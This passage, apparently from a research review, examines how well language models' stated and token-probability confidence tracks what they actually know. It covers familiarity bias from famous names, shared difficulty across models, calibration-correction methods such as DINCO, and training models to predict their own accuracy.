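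When the prompt restricted models to the document, the rating meant confidence in the document. The main correlations seem to include these ratings, because a correlation of −0.005 with the reported p-value of 0.81 implies about 2,300 responses, and the other two conditions could supply at most 1,600 for obscure subjects. If they are included, about a third of the ratings had little to do with what the model knew, and the correlation of 0.134 probably understates the link between confidence and knowledge. Counting a fact as known after a single correct answer would also weaken the measured link, because some of those answers were lucky guesses.

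The five-point scale left little room for differences. Gemini without extended reasoning chose 5 in 91% of its responses. A rating can also reveal little about the answer it accompanies. Claude gave a confidence of 4 in two conditions where it recalled the same facts about Seki, including his discovery of a comet and his guitar teaching, but it accepted that he was a politician in one and rejected this in the other.

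### Differences between models

The table shows how each model's confidence correlated with fame and with having known the fact, across famous and obscure subjects together.

| Model | Correlation with fame | Correlation with knowing the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended reasoning | 0.389 | 0.396 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.384 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.291 | 0.283 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.316 | 0.245 |
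| GPT-4o | 0.312 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.234 | 0.132 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | 0.196 | 0.104 |

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the confidence of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama depends more on fame than on knowledge, while Claude's depends equally on both. The table can't establish this, because confidence that depended only on fame would also correlate with knowledge. The two columns also use different kinds of correlation, so small gaps between them are hard to interpret. A better test would compare the models within each group.

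Claude also looks unusual in another analysis, though perhaps only because of how the study combined its conditions. In every other model, lower confidence went with adopting the document's answer (correlations of −0.16 to −0.23), while Claude's correlation was about zero. Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that Claude confidently followed documents even when told to rely on its own knowledge, which cancelled the normal pattern in the other conditions. But for obscure subjects, Claude's correlation was −0.587 when the analysis included the own-knowledge condition and left out only the one that told models to use the document. GPT-4o's correlation also weakened, from −0.726 in the same subset to −0.227 overall. The ratings given when models were told to use the document, and those for famous subjects, therefore seem a more likely cause than anything peculiar to Claude.

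### Difficulty that all models share

Even the weak link between confidence and knowledge may not reflect what a particular model knows. Some questions about obscure subjects are easier for every model, for example because a name suggests a country. A model could state higher confidence on questions that look easy, regardless of whether it knows the answer. Jeripity Venkata's comparison holds fame roughly constant, but not how difficult a question is for models in general.

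Moran and Whiting tried to separate shared difficulty from self-knowledge by comparing 20 models' yes-or-no judgments of whether they could answer the questions in six sets. Ordinary correlations would be misleading because some models answer yes much more readily than others. Suppose model A answers yes for 80 of 100 questions, model B answers yes for 30, and all of B's 30 are among A's 80. The ordinary correlation is only 0.33, although the models may rank the questions identically and differ only in how readily they answer yes.

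Tetrachoric factor analysis allows for such differences:

1. For each pair of models, count the questions where both say yes, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does.
2. Assume that each model has a hidden score for every question, that these scores follow a normal distribution, and that the model says yes when the score passes its own threshold.
3. Find the correlation between the two models' hidden scores that best reproduces the four counts. For A and B, it is close to 1.
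4. Put the correlations for all pairs in a table, and calculate how much of the variation a single underlying scale, or factor, can explain.

One factor explained about 55% of the variation in confidence on general-knowledge questions taken from the reading test SQuAD, with its passages removed. The models differed mainly in their thresholds along this shared scale. One factor also stood out on the MMLU-Pro exam questions, and two stood out on legal questions. Mathematics and coding showed no such simple pattern, and the assumption that scores are normally distributed seems to fail there.

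A shared scale doesn't rule out self-knowledge. The models might all judge difficulty from the same cues, such as the topic, the wording and the fame of the names, or each might draw on its own knowledge and agree with the others because they all learned from much the same text. Their actual performance on the general-knowledge questions was also largely shared, with one factor explaining about 68% of the variation.

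### Which of two models is surer

To distinguish these explanations, Moran and Whiting looked at questions on which two models differed. For each question, they subtracted model B's confidence from model A's, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and did the same with correctness. They calculated pairwise calibration, the rank correlation between the two lists of differences. If the models had separate self-knowledge, the one that said yes should tend to be the one that answered correctly.

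The average correlation was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics. To estimate what the correlation would be if each model's calibration were independent of the others', the researchers shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping its judgments paired with its own results. The real correlation was well below this estimate on the general-knowledge questions, so most of the models' calibration there was shared.

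Even a positive correlation can arise if a model has no information about which particular facts it has learned. Suppose two models judge difficulty identically, but one can answer the easiest 70% of questions and the other the easiest 40%. If each sets its confidence threshold to match, only the stronger model will say it can answer the questions in between, and only it will get them right. The only information each model needs about itself is its overall accuracy.

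When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every set except one of the two mathematics sets. The correlation on that set came mainly from pairs in which only one model had training in extended reasoning. The reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could, so their confidence may have been useful, but it came from attempting the answer.

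We would expect these results if confidence mostly reflected general difficulty. Such confidence would still help find a model's mistakes, but it wouldn't show which of two equally strong models knows a particular fact. The fame of the names might be one cue to difficulty, but Moran and Whiting didn't measure it.

### What a single yes or no can miss

A yes-or-no judgment doesn't show how confident a model is. If one model has a 95% chance of answering a question and another has a 60% chance, both judgments may be yes, and the two models would then count as equally confident. Moran and Whiting also collected only one judgment and one answer per question for these comparisons. Chance variation in either would push the correlation towards zero, so the comparisons could miss some individual self-knowledge.

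The choice of questions may also have favoured difficulty shared across models. Some general-knowledge questions were probably ambiguous without their original passages, and any model could detect this from the wording, regardless of its prior knowledge.

The models' reasoning contained information missing from their yes-or-no answers. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as hedging words. On legal questions, the classifier predicted whether Gemini Flash's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.788, while the share of yes answers across 20 repeated judgments had an AUROC of 0.474. But the classifier was trained on questions with known results and used features of the question itself, so it may have learned how difficult questions are in general. On general knowledge, it did worse than GPT-4o's own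 judgments (0.683 versus 0.731).

### Confidence and reliable recall

Other experiments support self-knowledge more strongly, but they measure it differently. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers to each question and called a fact "Highly Known" if at least 85% were correct. They compared this label with the model's confidence in a single answer, which they calculated from its token probabilities. In all five models, more than 88% of the answers with confidence of at least 0.9 concerned Highly Known facts. At a confidence of 0.95, the share was above 95%.

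Some of this agreement follows from the method, because a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.9 will usually repeat that answer when sampled. The main additional finding is that such answers were usually correct. The figures would also need to be compared with the share of Highly Known facts among all the questions.

Zhou and colleagues don't rule out that easy questions produce both high confidence and reliable recall in every model. They could have tested this by checking whether GPT-4o's confidence predicted GPT-4o's recall better than Llama's confidence did.

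### Choosing whether to answer

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested whether models use their confidence to make decisions. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is to get as many correct answers as possible. The prompt includes examples of the teammate's earlier performance. A model with useful self-knowledge should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

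Many models did this to some extent. Ackerman measured the correlation between choosing to answer a question and having answered it correctly in an earlier test, after accounting for cues such as topic and length. The correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. An interim report on the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, found a correlation of at most 0.32 before accounting for these cues.

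A model's decisions followed its own uncertainty more closely than its correctness. Ackerman measured uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probabilities over the answer options, and found correlations of up to nearly 0.5 between this spread and the model's decisions. Comparing decisions with uncertainty is a fairer test of whether models use the information they have, because their probabilities didn't always separate right from wrong answers well.

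Ackerman partly controlled for shared difficulty. When a model's token probabilities were available, he asked it what share of college-educated people would know the answer, and removed the effect of this estimate. But a question that is hard for people may be easy for most language models, and vice versa, so other models' accuracy would have been a better control. The estimate and the other cues often predicted decisions at least as well as the model's own uncertainty or correctness did. Some cues were misleading. For example, several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at them.

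In a second experiment, the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and has to choose a different one. The results are harder to explain by difficulty alone, because recognising that a question is hard doesn't reveal which option the model chose. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more often than after a neutral prompt, in ways that random choice or added noise couldn't explain. This suggests they can partly anticipate their own answers, but it doesn't show that they know how likely those answers are to be right.

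Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, controlled for difficulty more directly. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions, then saw the same questions with an option to abstain. Even after the analysis accounted for how often GPT-4o answered each question correctly over 20 runs, confidence from the first round predicted which questions the models declined to answer. Stated confidence added information beyond token probabilities in all four models.

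For the three models other than GPT-4o, this control removes at least some shared difficulty, although one model's accuracy is an imperfect measure of it. But the result is about why a model abstains, not why it answers correctly. The model's decisions would look the same if the confidence signal it relied on partly reflected how famous a name is.

Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 27B by shifting its activations along a direction meant to represent confidence. The model abstained less when they shifted the activations towards high confidence and more when they shifted them towards low confidence. They had found the direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions where it only slightly preferred one. The direction may therefore partly represent the choice to abstain rather than confidence in an answer.

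### Confidence as a measure of difficulty

One model's uncertainty can indicate how hard a problem is for other models. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty by the share of other models that got a problem wrong. They reworded each problem in seven ways and recorded how often a model's answers disagreed. This inconsistency correlated with difficulty on two sets of mathematics problems (average correlations of 0.56 and 0.53) and in tests of reading, logic and general knowledge.

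The relationship remained among the mathematics problems the model had answered correctly, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.42. A signal drawn entirely from one model's behaviour can therefore carry a lot of information about shared difficulty, so finding such a signal isn't enough to establish individual self-knowledge.

The signal may still reflect the model's own chance of being right, because some correct answers to hard problems are lucky. Bao and colleagues would need to hold the model's own success rate constant, not just the correctness of one answer, to show that difficulty for others affected its uncertainty separately. Their main results also concern the consistency of answers, and stated confidence may follow difficulty more or less closely than consistency does.

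### Confidence in familiar wrong answers

Familiarity seems to affect confidence more clearly among wrong answers. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. When models answered wrongly about films and songs, they were more confident if the wrong answer appeared with the film or song in more Wikipedia articles. A model might, for example, name a film's producer when asked for its director. The rank correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 after accounting for how famous each name was on its own.

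The fame of the name in the question mattered less. For wrong answers, its correlation with confidence was about 0.05 for films and 0.16 for basketball players. This is weak evidence for familiarity bias like that in the Darwin's grandmother example.

However, Ni and colleagues used the average probability of the answer's tokens, not stated confidence. This measure can favour familiar names. Once a model has written "Steven" as a director's first name, "Spielberg" is easy to predict, which raises the average even if the model wasn't sure which director to name.

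A model's familiarity with the subject and answer together is also useful evidence that the answer is correct. For ChatGPT's correct answers about films, the film and director typically appeared together in nine Wikipedia articles, compared with two for its wrong answers. Confidence that ignored such associations would lose much of the information that makes it useful.

### When the model knows too little to object

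A model can also be overconfident because it knows too little about a subject. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give the example of a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is. It might assign 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. These confidences are inconsistent because only one of the claims can be true, yet they add up to 120%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this suggestibility, because seeing a claim in the prompt makes the model more willing to accept it.

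They tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions. For each question, the model rated its confidence in ten possible answers separately, and they added up the ratings. The total should be at most 1 if only one answer can be right. It often exceeded 1, and it tended to be higher for questions the model had answered wrongly. This fits the idea that models are more suggestible when they know less, although a wrong answer is only a rough sign of ignorance.

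The correction divides the model's confidence in its answer by its total confidence in that answer and its alternatives, called distractors. If f is the model's confidence, c₀ its answer and c a distractor, then

corrected confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ w(c) f(c)).

The weight w is lower for distractors that repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer. Suppose the model states 0.6 confidence in a birth year of 1980, 0.6 in 1990 and 0.3 in 1977, and each distractor has a weight of 1. The total is 1.5, and dividing by it lowers the confidence in 1980 to 0.4. If the total is below 1, the confidence doesn't change.

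The full method, DINCO, averages this corrected confidence with the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer. The table compares DINCO with the uncorrected confidence, the model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

| Method | Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
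| Agreement among samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| Corrected by distractors | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

The correction alone improved both calibration and discrimination over the uncorrected confidence. The version that used only stated confidence, without token probabilities, was less successful. For GPT-4.1, its calibration error was 0.161, better than the 0.220 for agreement among repeated samples, but its AUROC was 0.605, compared with 0.750, so a user choosing which answers to check would have done better with repeated sampling.

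Dividing by the total might also reduce familiarity bias. Suppose Darwin's name raised a model's confidence in every possible surname for his grandmother, such as "Wedgwood" or "Howard", by the same factor. Dividing would cancel that factor whenever the total exceeded 1. It wouldn't remove a boost that applied only to "Wedgwood", which the model might strongly associate with Darwin. Wang and Stengel-Eskin didn't compare famous and obscure subjects, so their results don't show whether the correction reduces this bias.

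## How a model's settled answer raises its confidence

A model can be very sure of an answer simply because training has led it to give that answer almost every time. If its confidence depends on how settled the answer is, it will be as sure of a wrong answer as of an equally settled correct one.

Output consistency measures this firmness. For a multiple-choice question with M options, where option i has probability pᵢ,

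consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

H is the entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more spread out. If one option has all the probability, H is zero and consistency is 1. If all the options are equally probable, H equals ln M and consistency is 0. With made-up probabilities, the two questions from earlier might look like this:

| | What did Joseph Aspdin patent? | What was Darwin's paternal grandmother's maiden name? |
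|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite | Portland cement, 0.94 | Wedgwood, 0.94 |
| Other options | 0.02 each | 0.02 each, including Howard |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.94 | 0.02 |

In both cases H is 0.293 and ln 4 is 1.386, which gives 0.79. The formula doesn't use the right answer, so it can't distinguish the fact from the mistake.

Consistency is still a useful guide if most of a model's firm answers are right, but some training seems to make answers firmer without making them much more accurate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six open models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. On MMLU, tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 points but calibration error by 13.1 points. In Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 49% to 57%, while calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.38.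 These calibration errors are based on the probabilities the models gave to the answer options.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, examined what a model's confidence depends on after training to estimate it. They used ten small open models and three kinds of multiple-choice question: academic subjects from MMLU-Pro, medical exams from MedMCQA, and arithmetic problems such as 48213 × 87. The models answered without reasoning first. The training worked as follows:

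1. The original model reads a question, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the right option. This is its accuracy on that question.
2. The researchers add a small set of trainable weights to the model, along with a probe that turns its final activations into a number from 0 to 1.
3. Given the question and options but no answer, the model produces this number. Training adjusts the added weights and the probe to bring the number closer to the recorded accuracy.
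4. The researchers test the result on categories left out of training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

Before training, the models stated their chance of being right as a percentage, and these percentages had an average correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy on the test questions. After training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73.

Training probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because the researchers also changed how they obtained the confidence. An untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers, so they couldn't compare the same method before and after training. The stated percentages may also have been unusually poor, because even the chat models received plain text instead of their normal chat format and had only five tokens to give a percentage. The larger models in Dai and Wang's tests stated much more informative confidences.

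### Why firm mistakes get high confidence

On the academic and medical questions, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical test questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Across models, the correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency.

A plot of this model's confidence against its accuracy is U-shaped. Confidence is high at the right, where the model gives the correct option a high probability, and lower in the middle, where it divides its probability among several options. Confidence is high again at the far left, where the correct option has almost no probability, often because the model gives most of it to a wrong one. The Aspdin question would be at the right of the U and the Darwin question at the left.

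This shape can arise even though training rewards accurate predictions. Suppose the model's favourite is right on 80% of the questions where its probabilities are 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. If it can't tell which ones those are, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is its mean accuracy on them:

0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.76.

It would therefore give a confidence of 0.76 to its answer about Darwin's grandmother, where its accuracy is 0.02.

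The same reasoning may explain why Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25% on the medical questions, although its accuracy on many of them was lower. If the model is equally likely to choose any of the four options, its accuracy is 25%. As its answers become more consistent, its average accuracy rises, provided that its consistent answers are usually right. To predict less than 25%, the model would need some sign that its most likely answer was wrong.

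Familiarity could cause some of these firm mistakes. For example, the model may have answered "Wedgwood" because many texts link that name to Darwin. However, Yax and colleagues didn't measure how familiar the names were, so their results suggest that firmness raises confidence, but not that familiarity caused the firmness.

### When confidence follows accuracy

In arithmetic, by contrast, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence tracked accuracy (a correlation of 0.99) more closely than consistency (0.84), so the model gave low confidence to many of the wrong answers it repeated. The test problems were multiplications by a single digit, and the training problems included harder multiplications as well as additions and subtractions with equally small numbers. The training problems were therefore much more similar to the test problems than questions about surgery are to questions about ophthalmology.

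This ability didn't transfer to other subjects. When models trained on arithmetic estimated their accuracy on academic or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency more closely, by 0.14 on average. Yax and colleagues also used numerical representations of the questions' text to measure how far each test question was from the 100 most similar training questions. The further away a question was, the more confidence tended to follow consistency rather than accuracy (r = 0.49).

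Their explanation is that a model learns from its record on a particular kind of question, as an outside observer could. A model can use consistency on any question, including on subjects where it has no such record. The arithmetic result may have another explanation. The 108,000 problems in the training set might have taught the adapted model to check the multiplication itself. It would then have gained knowledge that the original model lacked, instead of learning to judge what the original knew.

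The order of learning also suggests that consistency is the more general signal. Confidence began to follow consistency early in training on every dataset. With further training on the academic and medical questions, confidence came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but on the test questions it still followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The further training therefore mainly taught the models how well they did on questions they had already seen. On arithmetic, confidence switched to following accuracy almost at once, on both training and test problems.

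A probe at the end of the network might simply pick up the answer probabilities, which the model calculates from the same activations. To test this, the researchers repeated the training with a probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence on the academic and medical questions still followed consistency more closely than accuracy. On arithmetic, where confidence had followed accuracy more closely, most of that difference disappeared. The consistency signal therefore doesn't depend on the final layers, but following accuracy may require information that only later layers contain.

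### Training models to say whether they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, report more encouraging results on transfer. They asked a model a trivia question in one conversation and asked in a separate one whether it knew the answer, so it couldn't base its yes or no on an answer it had just given. They then trained the model with an evolution strategy, which makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the original weights towards the changes that scored best.

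A copy earned one point for a correct answer and another if its yes or no matched whether the answer was correct. Rewarding only the match would have let a model score perfectly by getting every answer wrong and always saying it didn't know.

Their main measure, d′, compares how often the model says yes when its answer is right with how often it says yes when its answer is wrong:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(yes rate when right) − Φ⁻¹(yes rate when wrong),

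where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. Before training, Qwen2.5 3B said yes for 23% of the questions it answered correctly and 15% of those it got wrong, as calculated from the published results. This gives a d′ of 0.29. After training, the rates were 71% and 31%, which gives 1.02. Across five open models, d′ rose from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.95 without this training.

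Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no judgments matched its results on 90.7% of questions, but this agreement rate is misleading. The model answered 92.7% of questions correctly, so always saying yes would have given a higher rate. Its d′, which measures how well its judgments separated correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.68.

Park and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to other datasets and languages. This doesn't conflict with the findings of Yax and colleagues, because a model that learned to say yes when its answer was firm would also improve on new subjects, as long as its firm answers were usually right. A high d′ means the model says yes much more often to right answers than to wrong ones overall, but it doesn't show how often the model says yes to firm mistakes. To measure that, the researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers that the model gives equally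 consistently.

They also tried to rule out familiarity as an explanation by teaching models fictional facts before the training on trivia. The models became better at judging whether they knew these facts, though they had never practised doing so. But learning a fictional fact also makes its names familiar. The test can separate knowledge from familiarity only if it also includes questions that use the same names but whose answers the model hasn't learned, like the question about Darwin's grandmother.

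### Estimating confidence without answering

Answering a question may raise a model's confidence, because the model then favors the answer it gave. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tried to avoid this with Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. They asked the model to estimate how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, without answering any, and then asked for the answers in a separate prompt. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level.

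The table shows average calibration error in percentage points. The middle column is the fairest comparison because the model also gives a count out of ten in that case, but only after answering.

| Model | Answer and confidence together | Ten answers, then a count | Count without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

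Xu and colleagues swapped the averages for Claude and GPT-4o in their paper, and the table corrects them using the paper's results for each subject. The 58% reduction they report for GPT-4o, compared with giving an answer and a confidence together, is Claude's, and GPT-4o's reduction was 43%.

The method helped most on hard questions, where the models had been very overconfident. On easier ones, it could make them underconfident. Llama answered 90% of the college biology questions correctly with either method, but its calibration error rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points when it estimated without answering.

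GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on 100 open-ended questions from SimpleQA, a difficult factual benchmark. When it gave an answer and a confidence together, its average confidence was 87% and its accuracy was 31%. When it estimated its confidence without answering, its average confidence was 25% and its accuracy was 36%. The paper reports that calibration error fell from 56 to 6 points, but the 6 can't be right if the other figures are, because calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points here. An error of 11 points would still be a large improvement, but the model had gone from overconfident to underconfident.

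All the models became more confident when told to act as an expert and less confident when told to act as a layperson, but their accuracy barely changed, so lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean better self-knowledge. A single count for ten questions also can't show which answers are wrong.

### Confidence in an answer labelled as its own

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* placed each of a question's four options in turn either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then had the model rate how likely that option was to be right.

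Models were more confident when the option appeared as their own reply. On MMLU, the average increase across six open models was 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with a stated percentage, and 26.8 with labels from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2's confidence also rose, by 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points respectively. Some models barely changed, though. Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentage, for example, rose by only 1.5 points.

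The experiment shows the effect of attributing an answer to the model, whether or not the model would have chosen it. Three of the four options were wrong, and many were answers it would rarely give. When asking for a stated percentage, one prompt also said "your answer" and the other "the answer", which could account for some of the difference.

The paper recommends presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence, because this reduced calibration error. Much of the improvement may come from lower ratings overall. Only 25% of the options were right, but even when they appeared in the user's message, the average ratings for the four options added up to at least 135%, or about 34% each. Lowering every rating slightly would therefore have improved calibration without helping the model tell right options from wrong ones. When the model stated its confidence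 as a percentage, attributing the options to the model instead of the user raised confidence by 18.1 points and calibration error by 17.9, much as we would expect if all the ratings rose together.

### Sticking with a visible answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of an answer the model had chosen itself. Gemma 3 12B picked one of two latitudes for a city, then could change its answer. The second prompt either showed its first choice or replaced it with "xx". Hiding the first choice would be difficult with people, who remember what they chose.

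Most prompts also included advice from a second, fictional model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. Across all conditions, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when it couldn't. Without advice, it never changed an answer it could see.

Seeing the choice also raised Gemma's confidence in it, as measured by the option's probability. This increase is hard to justify, because the first choice came from the model's own probabilities and gives it no new evidence about the city. Advice is different. If a model is 80% confident and an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to

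(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

Gemma reacted more strongly to opposing advice than this rule prescribes, so seeing its own answer made it more confident, but it could still change that answer. Some of the changes when the answer was hidden may also have come from random sampling or the unusual "xx" in the prompt.

### Confidence and standing by an answer

Stated confidence may partly reflect how ready a model is to stand by its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence. The models later saw each answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". They had not been told about this choice when they rated their confidence.

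For four models answering without extended reasoning, confidence stated as a number separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68, while calibrated token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence was usually a better predictor of whether a model would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right. When the models chose their confidence from a set of labels, the AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for standing by the answer than for correctness.

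A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. For example, if a model withheld every answer it had rated below 60, its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly, even if they predicted correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decisions but was close to chance at predicting correctness.

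A token probability measures how strongly a model favours an answer, and here it predicted correctness better than the model's own rating did. The strength of that preference therefore contains useful information about what the model knows. A stated rating can lose some of this information and can also be influenced by the model's tendency to stand by its answer.

### Why seeing the answer can help and hurt

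Seeing an answer can improve a model's discrimination while worsening its calibration, so these results do not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that GPT-4o ranked its answers better by comparing questions when it could see those answers. That finding concerned discrimination, while the studies that hid answers or attributed them to a user mainly measured calibration.

Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right. Without seeing its answers, it gives each question a confidence of 0.6. Its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. After seeing its answers, it gives 0.95 to the right ones and 0.75 to the wrong ones. Its AUROC rises to 1, but its calibration error rises to

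0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.33.

When a model compares two questions, it only has to decide which answer it is more sure of. If seeing its answers raises its confidence in both by the same amount, the comparison doesn't change. Seeing them can still help it notice that one is firm and the other is a guess, or that one looks implausible. This would explain the better ranking, although GPT-4o was also asked a different question when its answers were hidden.

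Firm mistakes can still mislead a model when it compares its answers. The answers about Aspdin and Darwin's grandmother both have a consistency of 0.79, so the model can't use firmness to tell which one is correct. If the wrong answer, "Wedgwood", were slightly firmer than "Portland cement", a model that relied on firmness would rank it first.

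## How familiarity can bias a comparison between two questions

Comparing a model's confidence in its answers to two questions cancels out anything that raises both equally. But a famous name usually appears in only one of the questions, so any confidence it adds can bias the comparison.

### A simple model of the bias

The following model is an illustration with made-up numbers. Let k be the chance that a language model answers a question correctly, and let f be the fame of the name in it, from 0 to 1, as a stand-in for familiarity. The question's pull is

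u = a × k + b × f,

where a and b set how much knowledge and fame count. The chance that the model prefers question i to question j is the logistic function of the difference:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ)).

Suppose question 1 is about someone famous (f = 1.0), and the model has a 0.4 chance of answering it correctly. Question 2 is about someone obscure (f = 0.1), and the model's chance is 0.9. If the weights on the chance of a correct answer (a) and on fame (b) are both 2, the questions score 2.8 and 2.0, and the model picks question 1 69% of the time. If fame had no weight (b = 0), the scores would be 0.8 and 1.8, and the model would pick question 1 only 27% of the time.

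Here, fame outweighs knowledge when b exceeds about 1.1. When b is lower, the model usually picks the right question, but less often than it would without the bias.

The same weights can be applied to a pool of four questions, each compared equally often with the other three:

| Question | k | f | Pull | Comparisons won | Won if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, well known to the model | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 84% | 65% |
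| Famous, poorly known | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 61% | 35% |
| Obscure, well known to the model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 39% | 65% |
| Obscure, poorly known | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 16% | 35% |

More comparisons don't correct the order of the two middle rows. If the model compares questions 1 and 2 repeatedly and each choice is an independent draw, question 1 has an 82% chance of winning the majority with 5 comparisons, 94% with 15 and over 99.9% with 101. Extra comparisons make the wrong ranking more certain because they remove the noise but not the effect of fame. With enough data, Bradley-Terry recovers the differences in u, which includes fame.

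A positive b doesn't always make the overall ranking worse. If the model can only roughly estimate k, giving fame some weight could reduce total errors while still misleading the model about exceptions such as Darwin's grandmother.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found the same problem in models that judge the quality of answers. They built sets of 30 answers with known numbers of true and false statements, then added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some, regardless of the answers' quality. An ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking based on Llama 3.1 8B's preferences identified only half of the five best answers on average, and more comparisons didn't help, because Llama favoured elaborate answers.

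The preferences alone can't show that there is a bias. In the example, question 1 wins 69% of the time because its fame outweighs the model's lack of knowledge. But it would win just as often if fame had no effect and the model's chances of being right were 1.0 and 0.6, because the pulls would be 2.0 and 1.2, which still differ by 0.8. Xu and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons can distinguish such explanations if each item has its own unknown quality and a fixed value of the biasing feature. In 48 sets of real judgments, every possible size of bias fitted the data equally well. Detecting familiarity bias therefore requires a separate measure of what the model knows.

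### Asking models which name they know better

The closest direct evidence comes from Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. They asked 36 models an open-ended question about each of 4,685 people, tools and other entities. Another model counted a response as recognition only if it contained a specific, correct fact that couldn't be guessed from the question. A name's NameRank is the share of models that recognised it, which may differ from its fame among people.

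Three of these models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared 3,350 pairs of names drawn from 400 real entities and 30 fictional ones. For each pair, the model said which entity it knew more specific, verifiable facts about. It could also answer that it knew both equally well or recognised neither. A version of Bradley-Terry that allows ties turned each model's choices into a ranking of the entities.

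The rankings correlated with NameRank at 0.53 to 0.61. Among names a model had recognised, its ranking had almost no correlation (−0.09 to 0.04) with how much of a reference answer its earlier response had covered correctly. The three models' rankings agreed closely with one another, at 0.90 to 0.91. Li and Shi conclude that the rankings reflected a shared impression of how well known each name is, rather than each model's own knowledge. Moran and Whiting similarly found that models make largely the same judgments about which questions they can answer.

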